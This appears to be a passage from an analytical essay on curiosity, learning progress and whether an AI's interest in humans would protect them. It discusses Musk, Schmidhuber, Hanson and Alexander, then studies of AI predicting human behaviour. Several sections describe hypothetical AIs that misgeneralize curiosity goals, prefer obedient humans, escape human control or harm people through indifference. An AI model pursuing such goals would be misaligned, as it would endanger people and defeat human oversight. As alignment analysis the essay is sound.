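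Players who had found the 2-franc prize spent the most time in the side area, and their searches did not get noticeably shorter over the remaining four rounds. Players who had found the 4-franc prize explored much less, but some still went into the side area. Getting lost doesn't fully explain these visits, since 30 of the 57 players correctly drew the whole path from the dead ends to the last picture before the prize when the researchers asked everyone to map the maze at the end.

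Modirshanechi and colleagues then compared computer models of the players. All the models assumed that players wanted prizes, but each made a different assumption about what else attracted them. Players seeking information gain would lose interest in the side area once they learned that the pictures came at random, while players seeking surprise or novelty would keep going back. The novelty model fitted most players best, followed by the information-gain model. By the fifth round, the novelty model predicted more than 60% of their clicks, compared with 33% for guessing.

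This is an exception to the idea that people leave when there is nothing more to learn, but the players were searching for money. Those with the 2-franc prize knew that better prizes existed and could not know that they would almost certainly never reach them. The players with the 4-franc prize are a cleaner test of curiosity, and they explored the least. Modirshanechi and colleagues say it is unclear whether people explore in the same way when no reward is at stake. They also say that their model, which has about 30 adjustable parameters, summarizes what people did and not necessarily how they think.

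The experiment may even have underestimated how long people can stay interested. The researchers excluded four players who took more than three times as many steps as their group's average, assuming they weren't paying attention. Three of the four had found the 4-franc prize. The excluded players may have been clicking carelessly, or they may have been the ones who most enjoyed looking at the pictures.

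With 50 pictures, novelty can take a long time to wear off. The experiment ended after five rounds, so we don't know whether the players would eventually have grown tired of the side area. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare the players' behavior to scrolling through videos on social media, where new material doesn't run out. Someone may be able to predict what kind of video comes next and still want to see it.

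## When does interest survive mastery?

People rarely stay interested in a particular question once they know the answer, but their interest in a whole subject often grows as they learn more about it. They also go back to songs, places and tools they know thoroughly. The learning-progress account predicts that people will stay with something while they are still learning from it. If they stay after they have stopped learning, either the account is wrong or something other than interest is keeping them there.

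A defender of the account could use that last possibility to explain away any counterexample, so it is a good reply only when there is separate evidence of another motive.

### Experts who want to know more

A child might see a hawk catch a pigeon, join a bird club, start asking questions nobody at the club has raised, and still be keeping records of hawks forty years later. Hidi and Renninger (2006), in *The Four-Phase Model Of Interest Development*, divide such development into four phases: something triggers an interest, the person's surroundings maintain it, an individual interest begins to emerge, and eventually it becomes well developed. Renninger, in *Interest and Motivation in Informal Science Learning*, explains that interest in this sense includes stored knowledge and value as well as feelings. People in the later phases are more likely to ask their own questions and look for answers.

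On this view, knowing more should make people more curious, and there is some evidence that it does. In one set of experiments, psychologists tested students' knowledge of football and cooking, then taught them made-up facts about both so that nobody could already know them. Students who knew more about football learned the football facts better, but not the cooking facts. Their curiosity about each fact helped explain the advantage.

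Rotgans and Schmidt (2017), in *The relation between individual interest and knowledge acquisition*, measured knowledge and interest twice in 186 students in Singapore to find out which comes first. Earlier knowledge predicted later interest, but earlier interest did not predict later knowledge. They concluded that lasting interest is a by-product of learning, and two further studies, with 68 and 108 students, supported this. Hidi and Renninger criticized the method, and Schmidt and Rotgans (2017), in *Like it or not*, defended it as a better test of cause and effect than a simple correlation. The method still can't rule out every other cause, such as a good teacher who improves students' knowledge first and their enthusiasm later.

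Rotgans and Schmidt had earlier found what looks like the opposite. In *Situational interest and learning* (2014), they gave 32 secondary-school students the problem of why Japan was able to conquer Singapore in the Second World War. Interest rose only among students who didn't already know the reasons. In a separate three-hour lesson with 86 students, interest in the problem fell as their knowledge of it increased.

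These results are compatible because one concerns a subject and the other a single problem. An answer closes one gap in a person's knowledge but can expose others. Someone who learns that whales descend from land animals can then ask what happened to their hind legs. *Interest development* (2017) reports research in which repeatedly arousing primary-school science students' interest affected how their lasting interest in the subject grew. A lasting interest may therefore consist partly of many short ones, each of which ends.

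People also need to notice the gap. Frede, Bardach and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity*, ran two experiments with about 500 people each. Participants answered three questions on each of six topics in elephant conservation, then chose whether to read a chapter on each topic. Before each choice, half of them saw a bar showing how much they knew. When the bar showed one or two correct answers, they were more likely to read the chapter than people who saw no bar. Frede and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which people rated their curiosity after learning whether their answer was right. Confident people became more curious if they learned they were wrong and lost their curiosity if they learned they were right.

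So expertise fits the learning-progress account as long as the expert is still learning. A harder test would be an expert with nothing left to learn. Studies of schoolchildren can't provide that test, because no child has learned all of physics. In a 2026 restatement of their model, Hidi and Renninger described the long-range course of interest as linear, with normal fluctuations. That may be true of students without being true of someone who has learned everything in a subject.

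Renninger describes a 17-year-old, a composite of several real students, who loves physics and keeps returning to a laboratory at the University of Göttingen to find out how a CD player works. Renninger expects that the student would stop coming if the laboratory no longer offered a chance to stretch their knowledge, but would stay interested in physics. Even a strong interest in a subject may do little to sustain interest in one part of it. Rotgans and Schmidt (2017), in *How individual interest influences situational interest*, found that students' lasting interest affected their interest in a task only at the beginning.

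### Songs people play again

People often like something more after encountering it several times, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. *Discovery Dynamics* (2022), a paper about how people discover music, describes a meta-analysis by Montoya and colleagues of 268 curves from 81 articles, showing how liking changes with exposure. On average, liking rose with repeated exposure and then fell. This pattern held for things people saw but not for things they heard, so it doesn't settle whether liking for songs eventually falls too.

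*Ex2Vec* (2023) reports that, in music streaming data, the probability that people would listen to songs from new albums first rose with repeated exposure and then fell. For classic rock, which more listeners probably knew already, the probability fell from the start.

The learning-progress account can explain both results. A new song may be hard to follow at first, become more rewarding as the listener picks up its structure, and grow dull once there is nothing left to learn. But the psychologist Daniel Berlyne explained the same rise and fall without learning progress. In his account, familiarity makes a thing more pleasant, but overexposure makes it tedious, and the tedium eventually outweighs the pleasure. Counting plays can't distinguish between these explanations, so a researcher would have to test whether people's enjoyment was still rising after their predictions had stopped improving.

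If it was, that would show that people enjoy things they have mastered, but not that they find them interesting. Liking and interest can differ, as they did in Graf and Landwehr's experiment with abstract pictures. For example, someone who puts on an old favourite while washing up may not be listening for anything new.

A person who returns to a film after ten years has forgotten much of the plot and can enjoy working it out again. A city they lived in as a student can interest them again for the same reason, and because it will have changed. Schmidhuber's ideal agent stores everything it has ever sensed, so it would have nothing forgotten to rediscover. An AI with a very good memory might therefore have less reason than a person to go back to what it once enjoyed learning.

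### Why biologists study the same genes

Human geneticists mostly keep studying well-studied genes instead of moving to neglected ones, even though scientists work on discovering new things. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, found that the genes researchers had reported on by 1991 were 16% of all human genes but accounted for 49% of the literature on genes in 2015. At the rate biologists were taking up new genes, it would take at least another fifty years to study all human genes sufficiently.

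Some genes deserve more attention because they matter more to health. The most-studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least-studied to be sensitive to mutations that disable them, or to have turned up in genome-wide searches for links to diseases and other traits. But they received 13 times as much attention, so importance explains only part of the difference.

Convenience seems to explain much of the rest. Stoeger and colleagues trained a model to predict how many papers there were about each gene from its physical, chemical and biological features. Using just 15 features, the model ranked the genes fairly well, with a correlation of 0.61 between the predicted and actual rankings, where 1 would be a perfect match. These features included the gene's length and the amount of its protein in certain cells, which researchers had long suspected of making genes easier or harder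 to study with traditional methods. Adding how much biologists had published on related genes in animals such as mice and flies raised the correlation to 0.87.

A gene that is convenient to study can still offer learning progress. If a laboratory already has the right mice and chemicals for studying a gene, it may learn more about that gene in a month than it would about an unknown one. Thousands of published papers about a gene also don't mean that the laboratory has mastered it. And a field is made up of many learners, with each new doctoral student starting out knowing little about even the most famous gene.

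Other evidence is harder to explain as a search for knowledge. Experiments that measure thousands of genes at once often point to neglected ones. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* found that researchers tend to drop these genes when they summarize and write up their results, and that later studies don't pick them up. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* similarly reports that genes flagged by such experiments during the pandemic were still ignored unless they had been studied more than most before it. The researchers already had the new evidence, so the difficulty of getting it can't be the whole reason for the neglect. Stoeger and colleagues suggest that working on little-known genes may also be a career risk for young scientists.

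The gene studies are therefore weak evidence that interest survives mastery, but good evidence that scientists can keep studying topics that past work has made easy and safe to study. An AI with a lot of data about humans and tools designed to study them might keep studying them for similar reasons. It would have less reason to do so if it could easily build new tools.

### Knowledge that is likely to be needed

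Curiosity may also depend on how useful the knowledge will be. Dubey and Griffiths (2017), in *A rational analysis of curiosity*, imagine a learner who will face a series of items and gets a reward for responding correctly to each. Every item has a need probability p, the chance that it will come up. After h exposures to the item, the learner knows the right response with probability

c = 1 − e^(−h)

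The value of everything the learner knows is the sum of p · c over all the items. Dubey and Griffiths define curiosity about an item as the rate at which another exposure would raise this value:

curiosity = p · e^(−h)

If an item's need probability, p, doesn't depend on how many times the learner has met it, h, curiosity is highest for completely new items and falls with each exposure. But in many environments, common things are likely to come up again. If p is proportional to h, curiosity is proportional to h · e^(−h), which rises at first and peaks at one exposure, when the learner has a 63% chance of knowing the response. A tourist with one day in Lisbon might look at whatever is new, while someone who has just moved there would do better to learn the streets they half know and will use again.

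Dubey and Griffiths tested this with 40 trivia questions. Participants rated how confident they were of knowing each answer, and could then reveal as many answers as they liked by waiting ten seconds for each. Afterwards they took a ten-question quiz that paid 8 cents per correct answer. One group knew the quiz would favour questions they had felt confident about, and the other knew its questions would be chosen at random.

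The first group was most likely to reveal answers they were moderately confident about, and the second group was most likely to reveal those they were least confident about. By the fitted curves, both groups were still less likely to reveal an answer they were certain of than one they had no idea about, by about 15 percentage points in the first group and about 23 in the second. Usefulness changed which gaps in their knowledge people wanted to fill, but it did not make either group want answers they already had.

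The quiz paid participants, so some may have revealed answers for the money rather than out of curiosity. Dubey and Griffiths also excluded 78 of the 298 participants because they had revealed almost nothing or almost everything, and these may have been the least and most curious people.

In the formula, need multiplies learning, much like the weight Looks proposed, so curiosity still tends to zero as the learner approaches mastery. If an item is a thousand times as likely to come up, the learner's curiosity about it stays above a given level for only about seven more exposures, because e⁷ is roughly 1,100. Usefulness can prolong curiosity more when learning is slow. For the coin of unknown bias, the gain from the nth flip is about 1/(2n), so a learner who gave the coin a thousand times the weight would keep flipping it about a thousand times as long.

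A learner can also use something it has mastered to learn about something else. A biologist who understands a microscope completely still needs it to look at cells. An AI might keep humans for the same reason until it had a better instrument.

### Wanting to have an effect

A child who knows exactly what a light switch does may go on flicking it, and one possible reason is that the child enjoys being able to change something. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, studied a drive of this kind in artificial agents. Empowerment is the greatest amount of information an agent's actions could carry to its own sensors at a later time:

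empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here A is the agent's action, S′ is what it senses afterwards, and I is the number of bits that one provides about the other. The maximum is over all the probability distributions p(a) the agent could use to choose its actions. In a world without chance, the maximum is the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can produce. A piano with 88 working keys offers log₂ 88, or about 6.5 bits, for one note, and about 12.9 bits for two in a row. A piano that plays the same note whichever key the agent presses offers none. Static on a screen also offers none if the agent can't affect it, however unpredictable it is.

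Empowerment depends on what the agent could do next, not on what it has learned. Salge and colleagues point out that it can therefore motivate an agent even when there is nothing new to learn. Better predictions may even make a situation more attractive, because the agent needs to know what its actions do before it can tell how many options it has.

Salge and colleagues put an agent with this drive into a simulated, Minecraft-inspired world of blocks and gave it no task. Agents with different bodies built different structures. When the world contained a hazard, the agent first made sure it would survive and then made more of the world accessible to itself. These simulations are simple, but they show that a drive without an outside goal need not fade as the agent comes to understand its world. Salge and colleagues also mention research in which people were frustrated when they had little empowerment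 in a control task.

Empowerment is the clearest exception to the general rule that understanding removes an agent's reasons to stay. It doesn't refute the learning-progress account of interest, because the agent isn't staying to learn. Empowerment measures only what the agent could do, so an agent might prefer a room with a piano even if it never plays it.

An AI that sought empowerment might keep humans it understood perfectly if they gave it more ways to affect the world. But it would have reason to prefer obedient ones, because human independence would count as noise in this measure. A person who reliably carries out whichever of four requests the AI makes gives it 2 bits of empowerment. If the person does so only half the time, and otherwise does one of the other three things at random, this falls to about 0.2 bits.

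### What can hold a system after mastery

Attachment can also keep someone close to a person they know thoroughly. An old couple may be able to finish each other's stories and still want to spend the evening together. A learner motivated only by learning progress would leave for a stranger it could learn more from, whereas attachment is to a particular person. Getting to know someone may help attachment form, but the attachment can last after the learning stops.

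Of the five factors in the table, only new gaps keep a system engaged with something by giving it more to learn about that thing. They are also the only factor that could make an AI's interest in humans a protection for them. The other four could keep an AI from abandoning humans it understood, but only if it had some motive besides interest in them.

| What holds the system | Example | Does it come from learning? | What could end it |
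|---|---|---|---|
| New gaps | A birdwatcher's next question | Yes | No more questions the system can make progress on |
| Pleasure in the familiar | A favourite song | It needs some exposure, but not continued learning | Too much repetition |
| Usefulness | A clock or a microscope | Only if the use is to learn about something else | A better or cheaper substitute |
| Control | A piano | No, though the system must know what its actions do | Loss of influence, or more options elsewhere |
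| Attachment | An old friend | No, though learning may help it form | A change in the relationship |

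## Why would being interesting protect humans from an AI?

A curious AI would have a reason to keep humans alive if it could learn more from a world with people than from one without them. Musk has argued since 2023 that this makes curiosity one of the safest motives to give an AI. Schmidhuber thinks some AIs will be fascinated by life, but only until they understand it. The idea that being interesting can keep people alive is older than both of these views, and an early version was advice for people who might be living in a computer simulation.

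### Advice for people in a simulation

The economist Robin Hanson (2001), in *How To Live In A Simulation*, considered how people should behave if their descendants might be simulating them. He expected some simulations to serve historical research, but thought most might be entertainment. In his example, the simulators put on a party at the turn of the millennium so that one guest from the future can attend. If the guest gets bored, the simulation may end, along with everyone else's life. A simulated partygoer who wants to live should therefore make sure the guest has a good time and doesn't leave.

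Nobody knows whether there is a guest among the people around them, or who it is. Hanson argued that the possibility should still influence people's decisions, and more so the likelier they think it is. He advised them to be dramatic, to take part in events that historians will consider pivotal, and to keep famous people interested, since a guest might be playing one of them. They might also try to keep an especially interesting event going, in case the simulation ends soon after it does.

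In Hanson's scenario, a person can be interesting without living well. His list of ways to be dramatic includes being violent and pathetic, and he suggested that martyrdom might be worthwhile if it made a story that other descendants wanted to simulate. Being interesting also doesn't save everyone, because simulators can save computing power by using crude programs for people far from the guest. If the guest leaves a party and walks into the street, the simulators might erase the people at the party and create a new crowd outside.

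New Scientist (2002) reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work on simulations had inspired the essay, considered the advice useless because it is almost impossible to work out what our world is for. One audience might want outrageous behaviour, while another might reward blameless lives. People trying to interest an AI might likewise not know what it found interesting about them.

### Musk's case for a curious AI

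Elon Musk, who launched the AI company xAI in July 2023, said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious" and truth-seeking, because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He doubted that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined were as interesting as humanity (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*).

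Musk preferred making an AI curious to programming it with moral rules. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander quotes him arguing that somebody would have to decide whose morality to use, and that an AI that has learned what is good might flip and pursue the opposite. Alexander replies that curiosity could flip too, leaving an AI that preferred boring moon dust to people.

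Musk also wants a motive that would still protect humans after they had lost power. In *Elon Musk*, a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said it would be foolish to assume that humans could control AIs with a million times humanity's combined intelligence, but that people might be able to influence what such AIs valued. He argued that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would want to know where humanity was going, and would therefore want humanity to continue.

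Patel objected that humans might be less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk answered that eliminating humanity would only let the AI build a few more robots, much like the ones it already had. He said it would lose the information associated with humanity and never see how people might have developed.

This argument is stronger than the claim that nothing is more interesting than humans, because it only requires an AI to find humans worth the small share of resources they use. But it works best for an AI that already has access to the resources of space. Musk points out that Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's energy. An AI still confined to Earth would give up a much larger share of its resources by leaving the planet to people.

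### Chimpanzees in a reserve

Patel also pointed out that humans are trying to understand the universe but not helping chimpanzees expand. Musk replied that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have made protected zones for them. He hoped for something better for humans, and thought that with the right values, Grok would care about expanding human civilization.

Musk returned to the comparison in an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast in October 2026. In Huxiu's Chinese adaptation, *Musk's Latest Interview* (2026), he describes human civilization as a valuable sample for a curious system, and expects a superintelligence to treat people much as people treat chimpanzees in a reserve, watching from a distance without running their lives. In TMTPost's Chinese version, also titled *Musk's Latest Interview*, he says a curious AI would support humans to see what they become,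 but a superintelligence probably wouldn't care about them. Neither that version nor a Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *Without Money or Work* (2026), contains the phrase about a valuable sample, so it may be the adapter's wording. The argument itself matches what Musk told Patel in English.

The chimpanzee comparison gives two reasons for leaving a species alone. A primatologist wants chimpanzees to survive because she has more to learn from them. Most people leave chimpanzees alone because they rarely think about them. If an AI left humans alone for the second reason, its curiosity would not be protecting them. Chimpanzees are endangered despite the reserves set aside for them, largely because people hunt them and clear their forests for other purposes.

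In a December 2026 podcast by the magazine Tablet, Musk offered a reason why aliens might not have contacted us. According to ifeng's *Musk Says Superintelligence Will Far Surpass Humans* (2026), he suggested that they might see us as people on a passing boat see an island of chimpanzees. They would take a look and leave, because there would be nothing to talk about. If a superintelligence lost interest that quickly, being interesting would give humans very little protection.

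Besides calling humans interesting, Musk described them in the Tablet interview as a backup for civilization, because they have proved robust on Earth and digital superintelligence has not yet proved reliable. Humans would become less useful as a backup as the AI's record of reliability grew longer. Huxiu's adaptation of the interview also includes a proposal that an AI could aim to maximize humanity's overall freedom of action. An AI with that goal would have a reason to keep humans even if it didn't find them interesting.

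Like Hanson, Musk has applied the idea to simulations. He told Patel that if our world is a simulation, whoever runs it will end it when it gets boring. Only interesting simulations would survive, so he concluded that "the most interesting outcome is the most likely". But a world's survival would show only that it had been interesting enough up to now. If a television channel cancels every dull series after one season, every series in its second season had an interesting first one, but any could still be cancelled before a third.

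### Schmidhuber expects the interest to fade

In Scientific American's *Falling Walls* in 2017, Schmidhuber predicted that curious AIs would invent their own goals and quickly improve themselves. Some may stay fascinated by life, "at least as long as they don't fully understand it", but he thinks most will be attracted to space, which is hostile to humans but suits robots and has far more resources than Earth. He also said in a podcast with Lex Fridman that AIs would lose interest in humans, as anyone does in what they understand.

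His theory of compression progress predicts this for any subject. But the fascination could end earlier than his wording implies, because in that theory an agent can also lose interest in something it has not fully understood.

Schmidhuber relies on AIs being busy with one another and with space to keep humanity safe in the long run. He imagines many kinds of AI with partly conflicting goals, competing and cooperating in ways that people can't yet picture. Humans would have no significant role in spreading intelligence through the universe, but he tells readers that this is fine because he sees human civilization as one step towards greater complexity, not the last.

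If AIs spared humans because they were busy elsewhere, that protection, unlike protection based on interest, would not end once the AIs understood people. It might only begin then. But AIs that ignored humans would have no reason to avoid harming them by accident. Schmidhuber expects self-replicating robot factories to transform the solar system. If those factories captured most of the sunlight on its way to Earth, people would freeze even if no AI was hostile to them.

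### The argument in five premises

None of them sets the argument out step by step, but the full case for interest-based protection needs something like these premises:

1. The AI is curious.
2. Humans are the richest subject within its reach.
3. They stay so.
4. Studying them requires keeping them.
5. Keeping them means leaving them well.

If all five premises are true, humans will fare well under a curious AI for as long as it stays curious. The table compares the three positions. Hanson was writing about people who run simulations, so his column applies the premises to them rather than to an AI.

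| Premise | Hanson | Musk | Schmidhuber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Curious | Assumes observers who want entertainment or knowledge | Hopes to build such an AI, without guaranteeing it | Expects many such AIs |
| 2. Richest subject | Only if people make themselves interesting | Defends it by comparison with planets and identical robots | Denies it for most AIs, which will prefer space |
| 3. Stay so | Denies it, since the guest may get bored | Assumes it, because humanity will keep developing | Denies it once AIs understand life |
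| 4. Requires keeping them | True of the people on show, but not of everyone | Defends it, because eliminating humans loses information | Takes no position in his 2017 essay |
| 5. Leaving them well | Denies it, since suffering can be dramatic | Hopes for it, but his example is chimpanzees in reserves | Takes no position in his 2017 essay |

Musk's reply to Patel allows a weaker second premise, that humans are worth more to the AI than whatever else it could do with the resources they use. The third premise would then be that this remains true. This version of the argument can hold even if other subjects are more interesting, but it depends on what the AI gives up to keep humans as well as on how much it can learn from them.

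The sharpest disagreement between Musk and Schmidhuber is about the third premise. In Musk's argument, the AI wants to see where humanity goes, and new events will keep revealing more of that. He adds that people spread across several planets would be more interesting still. To hold the AI's interest, humanity would have to be open-ended, meaning that it keeps producing material that is both new to the AI and learnable by it. The AI would learn nothing from events it could already predict or from any random part of people's behaviour. How much of human behaviour an AI could predict is an empirical question that Musk's argument leaves open.

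Alexander doubts the later premises too. He expects that even an AI interested in human flourishing would eventually learn enough about it and want to study something else. He also points out that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies usually harms the flies.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. If the first had an 80% chance of being true, and each later one had an 80% chance given that the earlier ones were true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. If any premise is false, humans could still be safe for other reasons, but not because the AI found them interesting.

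### Can anyone train an AI to be curious in the right way?

Alexander has a separate objection to the first premise. He thinks developers couldn't make a maximally curious AI, because they don't know how to give an AI one goal rather than another that produces the same behaviour in training.

Suppose developers reward an AI whenever it does something that looks curious and punish it whenever it does something that doesn't. After many rounds it uncovers lost Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the icy moons of Neptune and passes every test of curiosity. Alexander describes three goals it might have learned:

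- It might want to know the nature and position of every atom in the solar system, giving more weight to those that humans find interesting. Once it was powerful enough, it could destroy the solar system, because it would know everything about empty space.
- It might be curious about things that exist but not about things that don't exist yet. It could then forbid people to have children, who would only make the world more complicated.
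- It might seek complexity as information theory measures it. Random noise can be more complex than people by such a measure, so the AI might replace people with noise.

Alexander admits the last case is exaggerated, but small artificial agents rewarded for prediction error made a similar mistake when they were drawn to a noisy television. The first case resembles the dark-room problem, in which an agent prefers an easily described world over one it can learn from.

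Research on artificial curiosity partly answers Alexander. Designers can calculate a reward from changes in the agent's own predictions, as Oudeyer and colleagues did with their robots, rather than judge which actions look curious. A reward for learning progress would not favour noise or an empty solar system for long. But an agent can still learn a goal that merely coincides with its reward during training. Rewarding learning progress also makes the third premise harder to defend, because progress ends once the agent has mastered what it is learning.

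Musk's description of xAI's methods does not include a reward of this kind. When Patel asked how he would keep Grok truthful as it became more capable, Musk mentioned sound reasoning from true premises, tests of whether an AI's inventions work in the physical world, and tools for tracing errors inside the model. These could make an AI more accurate, but an AI could design excellent rockets without any interest in learning about people.

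Alexander doesn't think Musk would have more trouble instilling a goal than other developers, but he thinks curiosity would make the problem harder to solve. Developers can practise on obedient AIs now because customers want AIs that follow instructions, but it is less clear what office work a maximally curious AI would do. Developers may also want to ask a slightly superhuman AI to help make its successors safe, and a curious one might prefer to study insects instead.

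He would therefore start with an AI that follows orders. Its owner could tell it to try being maximally curious, and tell it to stop if it began dissecting people. If curiosity were its basic goal from the start, there might be no way to stop it. His plan requires the AI to keep obeying, but Musk doubts that anything a million times more intelligent than humans would do so.

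## How well can humans be modeled, and would anything be left to learn?

AI systems can already predict how people behave on average in many experiments. They predict a particular person's answers less well, and the events of a particular life poorly. These errors leave an AI more to learn about humans only if it can still reduce them. If they are irreducible noise, humans would hold the attention of an AI whose interest depends on learning no better than static does.

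### Average behaviour in an experiment

Economists often publish a plan for an experiment before they run it. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave AI models such plans and asked them to forecast the results. The studies' findings all came out after the models' training data ended. The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts about 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, or about 4 millimetres in an experiment on adult height. Simply guessing the average effect in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082 standard deviations.

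Part of this error comes from the experiments, because a study with a limited number of participants only estimates the true effect. Even a perfect forecast of that effect would differ from the reported result. Vivalt subtracted this sampling error where the papers gave enough information. GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was then 0.0145, about 55% lower than the simple guess's 0.0323. The remaining error could come from facts about people that the model hasn't learned, or from details that the plans left out. Forecasts were more accurate when the plans were longer, so missing details probably account for some of it.

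Much older models could already do something similar. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans taking part in 70 survey experiments. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions.

The average of many choices can be easy to predict even when the individual choices are not. A model called Centaur predicts individual choices. Marcel Binz and colleagues made it by training the language model Llama 3.1 on 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. According to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), Centaur matched human behaviour better than existing cognitive models did, including on tasks outside its training data.

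Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on the same data to find out what limits their accuracy. Size made little difference. With suitable training settings, a 0.6-billion-parameter model did as well on new participants as their reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion parameters. Their 14-billion-parameter model had an average prediction error of 0.509 nats, the score a model would get by always giving the option the person chose a probability of about 60%.

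They also trained this model on a sixteenth of the data and then doubled the amount four times, which reduced the error by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008 nats. If the gains kept shrinking at the same average rate, unlimited data from the same experiments would reduce the error by only about another 0.03 nats, and the 60% would rise to about 62%. Four numbers are a weak basis for this extrapolation, but Oh and Gobet also conclude that more participants of the same kind would add little. They treat such models as estimates of the noise ceiling, the best prediction anyone could make given the randomness in people's choices, but they can't rule out that the choices contain structure this kind of training misses.

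The models were much further from a ceiling on eighteen experiments outside the training data. The eight models that Oh and Gobet compared most closely differed almost nine times as much in accuracy on these experiments, and the larger ones were clearly better. An AI could therefore predict people's choices in one set of experiments nearly as well as possible and still have a lot to learn from another.

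### One person's answers

A model can predict how a group will respond on average without predicting how its members will differ. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) studied digital twins, language models that simulate particular people using detailed information about them. The twins represented 2,058 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions. In an experiment on how the wording of a choice affects people's decisions, the wording shifted answers by 0.76 standard deviations among the humans and 0.94 among the twins. But among people who saw the same wording, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was only 0.003. The median correlation across 12 such comparisons was 0.028.

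Those twins used GPT-4.1-mini, a small, older model. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of people from the same group with their twins' answers on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. The average correlation was 0.20. Twins given only 14 demographic facts, such as age and education, reached 0.145, and their answers were on average about as close to the person's as those of the more detailed twins.

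AI twins predict a person's survey answers better when the questions are closer to the information the twins were given. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 Americans about their lives for around two hours each. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 used the interviews to predict their answers to the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family. The researchers withheld these answers from the model and asked people the same questions again two weeks later.

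| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a smaller model trained on other people's answers to these questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answer two weeks apart | 79.5% |

A model could exceed the last figure, even though it looks like a ceiling. Suppose someone would answer yes to a question on 80% of days, whatever they had said before. Their answers on two different days would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always predicted yes would be right 80% of the time. People's inconsistency shows that their answers contain noise, but we can't tell from it exactly how much a model could improve.

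More information about a person helps less and less. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining fifth still provided about three-quarters of the improvement over demographic facts.

Interviews and surveys didn't help predict people's choices in economic games played for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' average error was 0.29, about the same as the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. When people played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their first ones by only 0.21. This is good evidence that some of the twins' error was not noise, because people were consistent in ways the twins had missed.

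Better training can also show that some prediction errors were reducible. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Chiron on questionnaires, personal writing and experiments. It predicted people's withheld answers and choices with an average accuracy of 0.504 across 29 areas, compared with 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general-purpose models. Those models therefore missed some things that could be learned, though we can't tell from Chiron's score how much more could be.

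### One person's life

In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results were published in 2020, hundreds of researchers tried to predict six outcomes for American children and their families when the children were 15, using data from birth to age 9. The best entries did only modestly better than a simple model with four variables.

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used the same long-running study to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average every time. The best models typically scored only 0.01 higher than a model that used a single fact. A few outcomes were much easier to predict, including the child's height, with an R² of 0.62. The researchers used standard machine-learning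 methods on data from 2,121 families, so newer methods or larger samples might do better.

In a Dutch competition with far more data, 147 researchers tried to predict who would have a child within three years (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026, *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*). Some used a survey and some used government records covering about six million people. The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of actual births a model predicts with the share of its predicted births that happen. A perfect score is 1. The best score was 0.76 with the survey and 0.59 with the records. The best survey model missed a third of the people who had a child.

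Sivak and colleagues then estimated how well anyone could predict who would have a child if luck in reproduction were the only obstacle. They simulated people who knew whether they wanted a child and acted on it, but for whom conceiving, carrying a pregnancy to term and avoiding an unwanted one depended partly on luck. The best possible F1 score was between 0.86 and 0.94 for the survey and between 0.88 and 0.96 for the records, depending on how often contraception failed.

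The real models fell well short of these limits, so luck in reproduction explains only some of their errors. The rest could come from missing information, imperfect methods, or chance events that the simulation left out, such as losing a job or meeting a new partner.

### Noise, or something still to learn?

A low score alone doesn't show whether the remaining error is noise or undiscovered structure. An R² of 0.03 could mean that a teenager's grades depend mostly on events nobody could foresee, or mostly on habits the survey didn't cover. An AI that sought learning progress would soon lose interest in the teenager in the first case, but might have years of study ahead in the second. Elmoznino and colleagues proved a relation in which prediction error is the sum of irreducible noise and what a learner can still gain, and the score measures only that sum.

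One way to separate them is to see whether more data or different methods improve predictions. In the Dutch competition, the best model for the government records improved very little once it had data on about 100,000 people, and very different methods reached similar scores. All five top models also missed the same 21% of the people who had a child.

This shows only that those records held little more predictive information, not that prediction had reached a noise ceiling. For the same people, the best survey model made smaller errors than the best model trained on millions of records, largely because the survey included questions about whether and when people intended to have children. A learner that has exhausted one source of information about people can still learn a lot by asking them a question.

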